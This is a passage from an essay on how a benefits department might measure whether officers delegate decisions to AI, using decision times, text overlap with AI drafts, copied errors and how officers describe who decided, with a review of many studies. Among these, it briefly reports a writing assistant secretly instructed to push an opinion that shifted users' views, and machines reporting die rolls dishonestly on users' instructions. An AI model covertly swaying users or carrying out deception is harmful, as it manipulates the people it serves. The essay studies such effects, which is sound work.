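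The extra time did not reliably improve people's judgement either. Written explanations made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer. With explanations, people who had no previous experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of disagreements) as when it was right (76.7%). Similarly, Marusich and colleagues found that people took longest after reading extremely persuasive explanations but were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. Timing in that study started only once the text was complete.

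Higher stakes also slow people down. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had people diagnose an invented disease from X-rays of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that got 28 of 40 cases right. For one group, the disease was mild and participants believed they could earn a £1.50 bonus. For the other, it was life-threatening and they believed poor results could cost them £4.50. (Everyone received the full £4.50.) Among the 52 people analysed, those facing higher stakes took longer than the other group when using the AI, by 0.44 standard deviations, but they also followed more of its wrong diagnoses. When their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer less often (a median of 33%, compared with 42%), although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

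In the lower-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but about 40% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer when it was right. Slower people in this group relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. In the higher-stakes group, taking longer made almost no difference to whether people kept a correct answer (multiplying Johnson's estimates gives an odds ratio of 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1). The abstract's claim that people increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer is stronger than these estimates support. But because the relationship between time and reliance differed between the groups, a department can't assume that ten extra seconds mean the same thing on a routine renewal and on a claim that could leave someone homeless.

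People spend some of the recorded time finding information. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people to choose the coffee machine that would get them a cup soonest, given the walk and the queue. A headset showed them either a flat map or an "X-ray" view of the machines through the walls. An AI suggested a machine, and participants had 20 seconds to choose. They took 13.03 seconds with the X-ray view and 12.08 with the map. But people using the X-ray view had to turn around to find the machines. When the researchers subtracted the time before the first two machines came into view, the X-ray time fell to 11.23 seconds, which was shorter than the map time.

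The corrected figures are also open to doubt. The researchers subtracted no search time from the map times because they considered it negligible. They also excluded decisions that took more than 20 seconds, which removed 19 of 256 with the X-ray view and eight with the map. Both choices make the X-ray view look faster. Similarly, if scanned letters take fifteen seconds to load in a benefits office, the department must decide whether to count those seconds as part of the officer's decision time.

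A better display can shorten the time people need to judge an answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested a new display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. They judged 77% of all answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, too small a difference to be informative with 12 participants. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. All these estimates are very uncertain, and the display may have had no effect on speed. Still, a department that introduced such a display and saw times fall by 15% would have little reason to conclude that its staff had stopped judging cases.

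### Quick decisions and easy cases

Liu and colleagues interpret their corrected times as a sign of intuitive thinking rather than deeper engagement, because people using the X-ray view with the AI decided faster and less accurately than people using the map with the AI. But people were also much less accurate with the X-ray view when they had no AI. Some said that figures blocked their view of the queues or that distances were hard to judge, so people using the X-ray view may have thought just as hard but with worse information.

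There is a more general objection to inferring how someone thought from how long they took. Psychologists often model a choice between two options as the gathering of noisy evidence. The person continues until the evidence for one option outweighs the evidence for the other by a certain margin, then chooses it. A larger margin means more caution. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, v is the strength of the evidence and a is the margin she demands, then

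chance of a correct choice = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av).

The table uses illustrative values of v (2 for a clear file, 0.5 for an unclear one) and a (1 for a cautious officer, 0.5 for a hasty one). The times are scaled so that a cautious officer takes a minute on an unclear file.

| File | Officer | Average time | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Cautious | 31 seconds | 98% |
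| Clear | Hasty | 12 seconds | 88% |
| Unclear | Cautious | 60 seconds | 73% |
| Unclear | Hasty | 16 seconds | 62% |

The cautious officer takes half as long on the clear file and is right more often, although she demands just as much evidence and thinks in the same way. An observer who treated her quick decisions as careless and her slow ones as careful would trust the less accurate ones. Haste also shortens the time, but it lowers accuracy on files of the same difficulty. An observer therefore needs to know how hard the files were and how often she was right, as well as how long she took.

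A quick decision is also stronger evidence of delegation where delegation is more common. Suppose officers delegate 100 of 1,000 decisions and take under ten seconds on 90 of those 100. They judge the other 900 themselves, and 270 of these are easy enough to take under ten seconds too. Only 90 of the 360 quick decisions, or 25%, were delegated. In an office where officers delegate half of their decisions, the same rates give 75%.

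Spillner and colleagues found little sign that quick choices were careless. When participants had no AI to copy, 65.4% of their first choices were right if made in under two seconds, and 64.6% if made in over 20 seconds. Random guessing between two answers would give 50%, so many of the quick choices were probably real judgements, unless people did well by favouring the more common answer.

The final choices are harder to interpret. People got 75.1% right when they took under two seconds and 66.8% when they took over 20. Spillner and colleagues conclude that the quick participants tried as hard as the slow ones. However, the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so anyone who always accepted its suggestion without thinking would have scored about as well. The quick participants' accuracy could therefore reflect either careful judgement on easy cases or no judgement at all.

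### Finding a cut-off that means something

In educational testing, researchers can use response times to identify probable guesses. Some students who don't care about their result click through a computer-based test without reading the questions. On a question with four options, they should be right about 25% of the time. Researchers can sort the answers by response time and look for a time below which students do no better than this. Answers below that cut-off are probably guesses. The cut-off differs between questions, because a student can answer a one-line sum in the time it takes to read the first sentence of a long problem.

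The tester can use accuracy to check the cut-off. If 60% of the students who answer a question within four seconds get it right, four seconds is evidently enough for many of them to work out or remember the answer. The tester would then have to lower the cut-off or abandon it.

A benefits office can't copy this directly because the AI is usually right. If the system gets 95% of claims right, an officer who signs everything in two seconds will also get 95% right, so the office can't find the cut-off by looking for a drop in accuracy. It needs some claims with deliberately wrong recommendations and similar claims with correct ones, because an officer who overturns recommendations at random will catch some errors by luck. The cut-off is the time below which officers overturn wrong recommendations no more often than correct ones.

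The results for one type of claim might look like this:

| Time to action | Wrong recommendations overturned | Correct recommendations overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 2% | 2% |
| 5 to 15 seconds | 25% | 3% |
| 15 to 60 seconds | 70% | 4% |
| Over 60 seconds | 72% | 9% |

In this invented example, when officers decide in under five seconds, they show no sign of being able to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. Between five and fifteen seconds, some officers notice some errors, so an auditor couldn't call all of those decisions delegated. When officers take more than a minute, they catch hardly any more errors and wrongly override more correct recommendations.

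However, this comparison has a serious flaw. An officer who notices an error will usually stop to investigate, and may also have to type a justification before she can override. She might glance at each claim for four seconds, sign the ones that look right, and spend forty seconds on any that look wrong. None of the errors she catches would then appear among her decisions under five seconds, although she spots all of them within four. Someone reading the table would conclude that she judges nothing at that speed, even though four seconds is enough for her. The problem is much less serious in a multiple-choice test, where a student who knows the right answer can click on it as quickly as on a wrong one.

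The office can reduce the problem by using the officer's pace just before the seeded claim instead of her time on the claim itself, because noticing the error can't have changed her earlier pace. Suppose that officers who have been signing similar claims in about four seconds each miss nearly every seeded error, while those who have been taking thirty seconds catch 70%. Their pace would then be some evidence about their judgement. Tiredness or an easy run of claims could still explain part of the difference, so the office should place the seeded errors at random.

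Researchers could also show officers closed claims for five, fifteen or sixty seconds, chosen at random, and then give them as long as they liked to enter a decision. If nobody can detect a missing medical letter within five seconds, an officer who approves a claim faster than that in ordinary work can't have detected one in that time. If most officers can, five seconds is too high a cut-off for ruling out that check. Seeded errors would still be needed to measure what officers notice in ordinary work, because this test only measures what they can notice in the time available.

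Either method needs many claims. If officers miss all of 60 seeded errors while working at a given speed, their true catch rate at that speed could still be as high as 5%. If they handle only a fifth of claims that fast, the office needs about 300 seeded claims to get those 60, and another 300 for each further type of claim with its own cut-off. A small office would have to combine results from many officers, which hides how much faster the experienced ones recognise a problem.

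The cut-off also applies only to officers who hadn't seen the file before timing began, because someone who has already judged the claim can approve a matching recommendation at any speed. It stops being informative once officers know about it or the software makes them wait, since anyone can leave a claim open for fifteen seconds without reading it.

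## Does using the AI's words mean adopting its judgement?

Many decisions leave a written explanation as well as a time stamp. When the benefits officer refuses a claim, she has to give the applicant reasons, and the AI system may provide a paragraph that she can keep, rewrite or ignore. If her letter repeats it almost word for word, a reader may conclude that she also adopted the system's judgement.

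Writers use "convergence" for three things. An officer may copy text from an AI's answer into a letter. Her own wording may drift towards the model's over several months, until she writes "sustained functional limitation" even when the system is down. A whole population may also start using the words that chatbots favour. Strictly, vocabulary convergence is a change over time, and copying a paragraph needn't change how anyone writes. But only copied text bears closely on a single decision, because it connects one letter with one AI answer.

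### Measuring how much two texts share

Suppose the AI's draft contains the sentence "The applicant can walk 200 metres without help." The table compares it with three sentences an officer might send instead. For each, it shows how many of the officer's three-word sequences also appear in the draft, and the edit distance, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sentence into the other.

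| Officer's sentence | Three-word sequences shared | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant can walk 200 metres unaided. | 4 of 5 | 2 | Same |
| The applicant cannot walk 200 metres without help. | 3 of 6 | 1 | Opposite |
| He manages a couple of hundred yards on his own. | 0 of 8 | 10 | Nearly the same |

The sentence with "cannot" contradicts the draft but has the smallest edit distance. The sentence about yards agrees with the draft and shares no words with it.

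Researchers can compare meanings more directly with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. To compare two lists, researchers multiply them number by number, add up the products, and divide by the size of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

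This method should score the sentence about yards as similar to the draft, but it may also give a high score to the sentence with "cannot", which concerns the same person, activity and distance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* objects more broadly that both word-overlap and embedding scores usually give one figure for a whole note without showing what content changed.

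The amount of overlap also depends on the direction of the comparison. If an officer pastes a 50-word draft into a 500-word letter, she has kept 100% of the draft, but it makes up only 10% of her letter. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, used a score for each direction on 919 replies by clinicians at a Dutch hospital. ROUGE-1 measures the share of the draft's words that appear in the reply, and BLEU-1 the share of the reply's words that appear in the draft. The clinicians saw an AI draft with every patient's message and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page.

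The median ROUGE-1 score was 86% when clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft and 16% when they started from a blank page. When they started from the draft but changed it heavily, the median ROUGE-1 was 58% and the median BLEU-1 only 1%, which are hard to reconcile. The drafts in that group had about 50 words and the replies about 37, so if 58% of a draft was kept, its words should have filled most of the reply. BLEU scores usually include a penalty for short texts, but at these lengths it would be far too small to explain the gap. The study also used BLEU-1 to separate substantial from light use, so its finding that clinicians kept a substantial part of 43% of the drafts they started from depends on a doubtful score.

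### Words that chatbots made common

Researchers can also do without an AI draft for comparison by looking for words that became unusually common after chatbots spread, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. Suppose the trend from earlier years predicts that 1% of scientific abstracts will contain "delve", but 4% do. If chatbots caused the increase, they affected at least 3% of abstracts. The true share could be much higher, since a chatbot can rewrite an abstract without using that word.

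*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) applied this idea to medical research. A word can become more common for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The study left "mitogenome", which surged in 2016, out of one figure because it appeared mostly in a single journal. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the excess vocabulary implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates the share at 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. It used a new method and examined full papers, which have far more room for a chatbot's wording than abstracts, so the two figures can't be compared directly to measure growth.

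These counts show that chatbots have affected a great deal of writing, but they don't show what writers left the chatbots to do. Peer reviews come closer to a decision, because a reviewer advises whether to publish a paper. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that a language model may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for AI conferences. Some of those reviewers may have asked a chatbot to polish criticisms they had already worked out, and others may have asked it what was wrong with the paper, but both uses would produce similar word counts.

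Speech is better evidence that people have absorbed the words, because nobody can paste a sentence into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, with data that now run to April 2026. The researchers estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words that had followed a similar path before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers in science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than estimated. Its use later fell to about 15% below the estimate. The researchers suggest that speakers began to avoid the word as a mark of AI text, while OpenAI's newer models also used it less.

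They then tested 496 people individually. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When they described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word more often, by 58% to 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

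The experiment shows that brief exposure can change how people talk without their noticing. But it involved no decision, and someone who says "mug" because a chatbot did has still looked at the picture herself. The podcast trend is even weaker evidence of delegation, because a speaker may have picked up "delve" from a colleague and never used a chatbot. The word's decline doesn't mean that people became more independent either. An auditor who searched officers' letters for words typical of chatbots in 2023 would find fewer each year even if the officers copied just as much, because the words that models overuse have changed.

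### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Hospitals increasingly use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. A reply can be a final decision with serious consequences, for instance if it leads a parent to keep a sick child at home. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in the trade magazine Medical Economics, reports a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four.

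In one of the faulty drafts, the AI had attributed signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. Five of the 20 doctors caught the error. Since between seven and nine sent the draft unchanged, another six to eight must have edited it but left the error in. These doctors would be counted under edit distance as having at least partly made the text their own, although they passed on the AI's most important mistake.

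The simulation had no group of doctors who answered the same messages without a draft, so it can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. Light editing, like a high agreement rate, may reflect either an accurate model or too little scrutiny, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out. Heavy editing is also ambiguous, because the person editing may be wrong. The same paper cites a study in which AI and human reviewers extracted information about hospital quality, and human error caused nearly half of their disagreements.

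Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, compared doctors' replies with and without an AI draft. In 2023, six cancer specialists wrote their own replies to invented patient messages, then edited drafts by the AI model GPT-4. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other doctors sorted the content into ten categories, such as education, advice on self-care and instructions to come in for an examination. By this measure, the edited drafts differed clearly from the doctors' own replies, but not from the original drafts.

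The change affected substance as well as style. The drafts contained more patient education than the doctors' own replies but were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that doctors adopted the model's assessment and didn't just use the model to phrase their own. They also found that pairs of doctors agreed more when they edited drafts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from 0.10 to 0.52.

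That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Two doctors who each write 34 words may mention different things even if they would treat the patient identically. Giving both the same 169-word draft makes their replies more alike, even if each doctor checks every line. The instructions also asked the doctors to make the drafts clinically acceptable, which is a lower standard than writing the reply they would have chosen. The experiment shows that the drafts influenced what doctors told patients, but a doctor who read a draft, found it acceptable and left it unchanged had still judged it.

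Doctors rewrite much more in ordinary practice. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians started from a blank page for 42% of replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an American trial in which doctors used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another study it covers, doctors kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance. A reply that kept only "I'm sorry to hear you've been feeling unwell" would still show some overlap with the draft, even though the doctor had made every medical decision. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (Patient Care Online, 2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often miss the clinical context. This may be one reason doctors rewrite so much.

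### Writing assistants with opinions

Experiments have tested whether an AI's suggestions change what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an older model, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept its suggestions one word at a time or keep typing.

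The assistant's opinion affected not only the posts but also the views that participants reported in a survey afterwards. But participants who changed their minds may still have weighed the question themselves, as the weighing officer does when a recommendation persuades her.

A follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 weakens the evidence linking borrowed words to changed views. Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that suggestions nudged people's views even when people ignored the suggestions, an influence that a text-overlap measure would miss. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the shift also occurred when researchers warned participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, and that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments. The researchers attribute the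 shift to people writing the biased views themselves. If so, an officer who rewrites the AI's reasons in her own words may be more persuaded by them than one who pastes them in.

### Why wording can match without delegation

People pick up each other's words in any conversation. If a colleague calls a condition "fluctuating", the officer may well use the same word a minute later. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this habit in thousands of real ChatGPT conversations. The measure is the chance that someone uses a word right after their partner has used it, minus the chance that they use it in general. For common nouns, users scored 0.141, so they were about 14 percentage points more likely to use a noun if ChatGPT had just used it. Speakers in two collections of human conversations scored between 0.10 and 0.13. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites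 earlier research in which people adapted more when they believed their partner was a computer, but judging by Blevins's figures, any difference is now small. On this evidence, picking up a few of the AI's words is no more a sign of delegation than picking up a colleague's.

ChatGPT adapts even more than its users do, scoring 0.442 for nouns, about three times their score. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) likewise found that models strongly adapt their style to the conversation. When Jakesch and colleagues built their assistant, it followed participants who argued firmly for one side, and they had to insert further hidden instructions to keep it on the other. So if the officer types "his mobility looks adequate to me, please draft the reasons", and her letter and the AI's draft both contain "adequate mobility", the phrase came from her. The department can allow for this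 by counting only phrases that appeared in the AI's text before they appeared in anything she wrote.

The officer and the system also read the same file, so both will probably write "osteoarthritis of the left knee" because the doctor did, and both will quote the regulation that defines the allowance. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which a specialised chatbot's replies to 58 patient messages were very similar in content to the care team's replies. High similarity between two texts about the same case is therefore weak evidence that either writer saw the other's text.

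An officer may copy all of the AI's text and still have made the decision herself. Suppose the independent officer reads the file, decides to refuse, and then asks the AI to write the reasons because it writes faster than she does. Her letter matches the AI's text completely, and a log of what she pasted would look the same as the signing officer's. The difference is that she decided before the text appeared, which the department would have to record separately.

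Paraphrase creates the opposite error, where a judgement adopted from the AI looks like the officer's own. The signing officer can accept the recommendation without thought and then reword the reasons, or ask a second chatbot to do so, and her letter will share few phrases with the original. If officers learn that their department measures overlap, they have a strong incentive to do this.

Officers who write in a second language probably borrow more of the AI's wording, whether or not they delegate the decision. An officer who finds formal English difficult may judge each claim carefully and keep the AI's sentences because they are smoother than hers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* lists removing language barriers as a benefit of AI writing tools. Yakura and colleagues tested only self-described native English speakers, so their experiment does not measure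 how much more second-language writers borrow. Until someone measures this, a department that flags officers for high overlap risks flagging some of them because of their first language.

### Subtracting the overlap that would have occurred anyway

The department can remove some of these distortions by comparing the officer's letter with a second set of reasons that she never saw, written by the same model from the same file and for the same recommendation. Her letter should resemble this text only as much as two texts on the same case normally would.

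Suppose her letter contains 200 three-word sequences. Of these, 90 also appear in the AI text on her screen, an overlap of 45%, and 60 appear in the hidden text, an overlap of 30%. Then

45% − 30% = 15 percentage points.

Only about 30 of the 90 shared sequences can reflect her exposure to the text on her screen. She would probably have shared about 60 without seeing that text, because of the medical letters, the regulations and the usual wording of refusals.

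*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) uses a similar comparison for conversations about pictures. It pairs contributions from people who described the same picture at a similar stage of the game but to different partners. Any resemblance between these contributions can't come from the two people talking to each other, so the study can compare it with the resemblance between real partners' contributions.

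A single hidden text is an unreliable baseline, because a model can phrase the same reasons in many ways. If the department generates 20 hidden texts and the officer's letter shares between 25% and 36% of its sequences with each of them, a 45% overlap with the text she saw is unusually high. If the letter shares as much as 47% with some of the hidden texts, the text she saw may resemble her writing by chance. The hidden texts must also be generated from the same information as the visible one. If the AI was given her notes for the visible text, it should be given them for the hidden texts too, or the department will attribute her own phrases to the AI.

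The correction can also remove too much. An officer who has read the system's paragraphs every day for a year may have absorbed its style, as people absorbed the chatbot's synonyms in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues. Her letters will then resemble even the AI texts she never sees. Suppose the letters she wrote before the system arrived share only 22% of their sequences with AI texts on the same claims. The extra eight points in her current baseline could come from a year of exposure to the system, though new regulations or letter templates could also explain them. The correction subtracts those eight points along with the rest of the baseline, so the remaining 15 measure only what she took from this particular text.

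With enough claims, the department could hide the AI's reasons on a random half of them, showing only the recommendation, and then compare each letter with the AI's reasons for that claim. If letters shared an average of 45% with reasons the officers had seen and 30% with reasons they hadn't, the gap would again be 15 points, but the estimate would no longer depend on one hidden text being typical.

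Even so, the 15-point gap doesn't measure delegation, because an officer who judged the claim and liked three of the AI's sentences could produce the same gap as one who judged nothing and rewrote most of the paragraph. To test whether the corrected overlap is a useful sign, the department would have to check whether officers who borrow more of the AI's wording on ordinary claims also miss more seeded errors. It shouldn't use their letters on the seeded claims, because an officer who overturns a recommendation has to argue the opposite and will therefore borrow less.

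### Repeated mistakes, reasons and omissions

A distinctive mistake is much better evidence of copying than ordinary shared phrases. Suppose the AI dates a medical letter 14 March when the file says 4 March, and the officer's letter also says 14 March. If someone writing from the file would make that mistake once in a thousand letters, and someone relying on the AI's text would repeat it nine times in ten, the mistake is 900 times as likely if the officer copied. But it shows only where she got the date, and she may have thought hard about the applicant's mobility and copied the date to save time.

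A copied mistake is more informative if it bears on the decision. Suppose the AI writes that the applicant can walk 200 metres, the doctor's letter says 20 metres, and the officer refuses the claim because he can walk 200 metres. She either didn't read the doctor's letter, misread it or chose to trust the AI over it. In the first two cases she adopted the AI's central finding without testing it properly.

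*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* examines whether people who have worked with a biased AI repeat its errors later, without its help. Participants sorted images of tissue samples in a simulated medical diagnosis. Errors that persist after the AI has gone are strong evidence that it influenced the person, but they do not show that she is delegating at that moment. She no longer has an AI answer to settle the decision, so she is using her own judgement, which the AI has distorted.

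Correct letters can also contain clues, particularly in the choice of reasons. Suppose a file offers eight possible grounds for refusal, the AI mentions three, and the officer mentions the same three. This would happen by chance only once in 56 times if all combinations were equally likely, but some grounds are much stronger than others, so the department should find out how often officers who haven't seen the AI's reasons choose the same three. If 40% of them do, the match means little. A better test would be to prepare two AI texts that recommend refusal on different but equally good grounds, and show each to half the officers. If their letters mostly give whichever grounds they saw, the stated reasons came from the AI, though the officers may have decided to refuse for reasons of their own.

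The facts an officer leaves out may be the most revealing, because omissions are hard to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that a reviewer can see other errors on the page but has to recognise what is missing. A department could test this on closed claims by removing one decisive fact, such as a recent hospital stay, from a random half of the AI's texts while leaving it in every file. Suppose officers mention the stay in 85% of letters when the AI does and in 30% when it doesn't. In about 55% of letters, whether the stay appears would then depend on the AI's text. If the officers' decisions to pay or refuse also changed, the omission would have affected the outcome as well as the explanation.

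An officer may leave out a fact because she considered it and thought it irrelevant, so one omission proves little. A relevant fact that she adds is easier to interpret. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues give the example of a patient recovering from norovirus who needed to send in a stool sample. The AI's draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician agreed that the virus is contagious for three weeks but told the patient to wait four, and added what they would do if the result was high. The reply shares the draft's subject and some of its content, but the clinician changed the most important instruction. The benefits officer gives similar evidence of her own judgement when she cites a document that the AI's text ignored and explains how it affects the claim, unless she got the explanation by asking the AI again.

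## What does vague talk about who decided show?

Vague wording about who decided a claim doesn't prove that an officer left the decision to an AI. An officer can write "It was determined that the applicant does not qualify" and then give her own reasons, while a letter that begins "I refused this claim" can contain reasons copied from the AI. An auditor who suspects delegation may look for vague wording, such as "the system flagged it" or "we went with the recommendation", in letters and in officers' answers to questions about a case.

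Vague accounts of a decision leave out different things. "It was determined" omits who decided. "The system flagged it" mentions the AI but not what the officer did next, and "we went with the recommendation" indicates a choice but not who made it or why. "The system said refuse, so I signed" is clear, and it may be the most accurate account a signing officer could give. So a measure of delegation has to record more than whether a sentence sounds evasive.

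### Coding what people say

A researcher could code each statement for who it names as the decision-maker, whose reasons it gives, and whether it mentions anything that might have changed the decision.

| Statement | Named as deciding | Reasons given | Alternative mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was determined that the applicant does not qualify." | Nobody | None | No |
| "The system refused it because he can walk 200 metres." | The system | The system's | No |
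| "We went with the recommendation." | An unspecified group | None | No |
| "I refused it because the assessment says he can walk 200 metres." | The officer | From the file | No |
| "The system said refuse. I nearly paid because of the doctor's letter, but it's four years old." | The officer | From the file | Yes |

The last statement mentions the system but is the best sign that the officer weighed the case, so counting mentions of the AI would mislead. Adding the three answers into a single score would also lose information. For example, a Polish clerk who left a wrong profile unchanged because she feared her supervisor could have named an alternative and given good reasons for it, even though the computer's result decided the case.

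Two people should code the statements separately, without knowing which officers the department suspects. Their raw rate of agreement can be flattering when most statements fall into one category, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa instead:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders each mark 80 of 100 letters as naming nobody, and they agree on 80 letters. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of letters. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is poor. If each had marked half of the letters as naming nobody, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

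Coders who agree with one another may still read a sentence differently from the person who wrote it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 390 people write instructions for agents that would report die rolls for them, with more money for higher numbers. The writers classed 25% of their instructions as requests to cheat, while independent readers classed 40% that way. Most of the gap came from requests for partial cheating, which were presumably worded more ambiguously. The readers may have been right, since the writers had a reason to deny asking for cheating, but high agreement among coders wouldn't show which group was right.

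### No decision to describe, or something to blame

An officer who signs whatever the system recommends has no reasoning of her own to describe. If someone asks why she refused a claim, she can repeat the system's reasons, give none, or make some up. When she says "the system refused it", that is true. But an officer who spent half an hour on the file may say the same thing to an angry applicant to avoid blame.

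Comparing how she talks about welcome and unwelcome decisions can help separate these explanations. If she attributes 60% of her refusals and 60% of her payments to the system, she is probably not doing so mainly to avoid blame. If she attributes 60% of refusals but only 10% of payments to it, she may be claiming the popular decisions and disowning the rest. The same gap could also appear if she signs refusals without reading the files but judges payments carefully, perhaps because her manager questions every payment.

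Appeals offer a cleaner test. The department could ask officers to explain refusals that applicants have appealed against, choosing at random whether to ask just before or just after the officer learns the result. The result can't change who made the original decision. If officers name the system in 30% of explanations beforehand and in 50% after losing an appeal, the extra 20 points reflect the bad news, not how they decided.

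### Experiments on responsibility

Three experiments on handing work to machines are relevant to the blame explanation, though none recorded how people talk about a decision they have already made.

For *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2019) had 113 students chat by phone with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Each pair had to agree which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. Some used WhatsApp, and others used Allo, a now-discontinued Google app in which an AI suggested short replies. In half the conversations, the partner refused to agree. Afterwards, participants divided responsibility for the outcome into percentages adding up to 100.

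When the conversation failed, WhatsApp users gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, and Allo users gave theirs 64%. The shares they gave themselves, 16.5% with WhatsApp and 20.1% with Allo, were not clearly different. Allo's AI therefore reduced how much participants blamed their partner but not how much they blamed themselves, even though the partner never used the suggested replies. When the conversation succeeded, the AI's share of the responsibility was not clearly above zero.

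Only Allo users could assign responsibility to the AI, so part of the drop from 83.5% to 64% may have come from having a third box to fill in. They assigned the AI a negligible share of responsibility in successful conversations, which suggests that the extra box doesn't fully explain the drop. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that people use an AI to excuse their own conduct, as the officer would be doing.

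Hohenstein and Jung ran word-counting software on the chats. In failed conversations, Allo users wrote fewer pronouns, such as "I" and "them", and more causal words, such as "because". These differences don't show that people were playing down their own role, because the messages were written during the task, not in later accounts of who was responsible. The researchers also compared so many categories of words that some differences would appear by chance.

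The paper's title reverses "moral crumple zone", Elish's earlier term for a person who is blamed when a system they barely control fails, as the operators were after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. If the officer expects to be blamed in this way, she has a reason to write defensively whether or not she judged the claim.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) measured punishment with money. At a German university, 149 people solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for some participants and an algorithm for others, set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could then raise or lower the pay of the person who had made this choice for them by up to 40 units (€4). They set an amount for each possible choice and outcome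 before learning which had occurred.

People whose own answers caused a bad outcome received 8.53 units on average, while those who had delegated to an algorithm that failed received 12.96. Both figures are rewards, so "escaping punishment" here means getting about 44 cents more. With human delegates, the figures were 7.29 and 8.26, too close to establish a difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but they report no test of whether the advantage of delegating differed between the two groups. It was 3.46 units larger with machines, and a rough calculation from their p-values suggests that chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

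Participants didn't seem to exploit the advantage either. Of those offered the algorithm, 56% delegated, not clearly more than the 46% of those offered a person. They delegated mainly because they doubted their own answers, and the best predictor of delegation was how many puzzles they thought they had got wrong. They delegated openly, and nobody asked them to explain themselves.

In the first study by Köbis and colleagues, 597 people could earn more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, cheating was more common the less explicitly they had to ask for it. About 75% were honest if they had to specify which number to report for each roll, 50% if they chose example data to train the machine, and 15% if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

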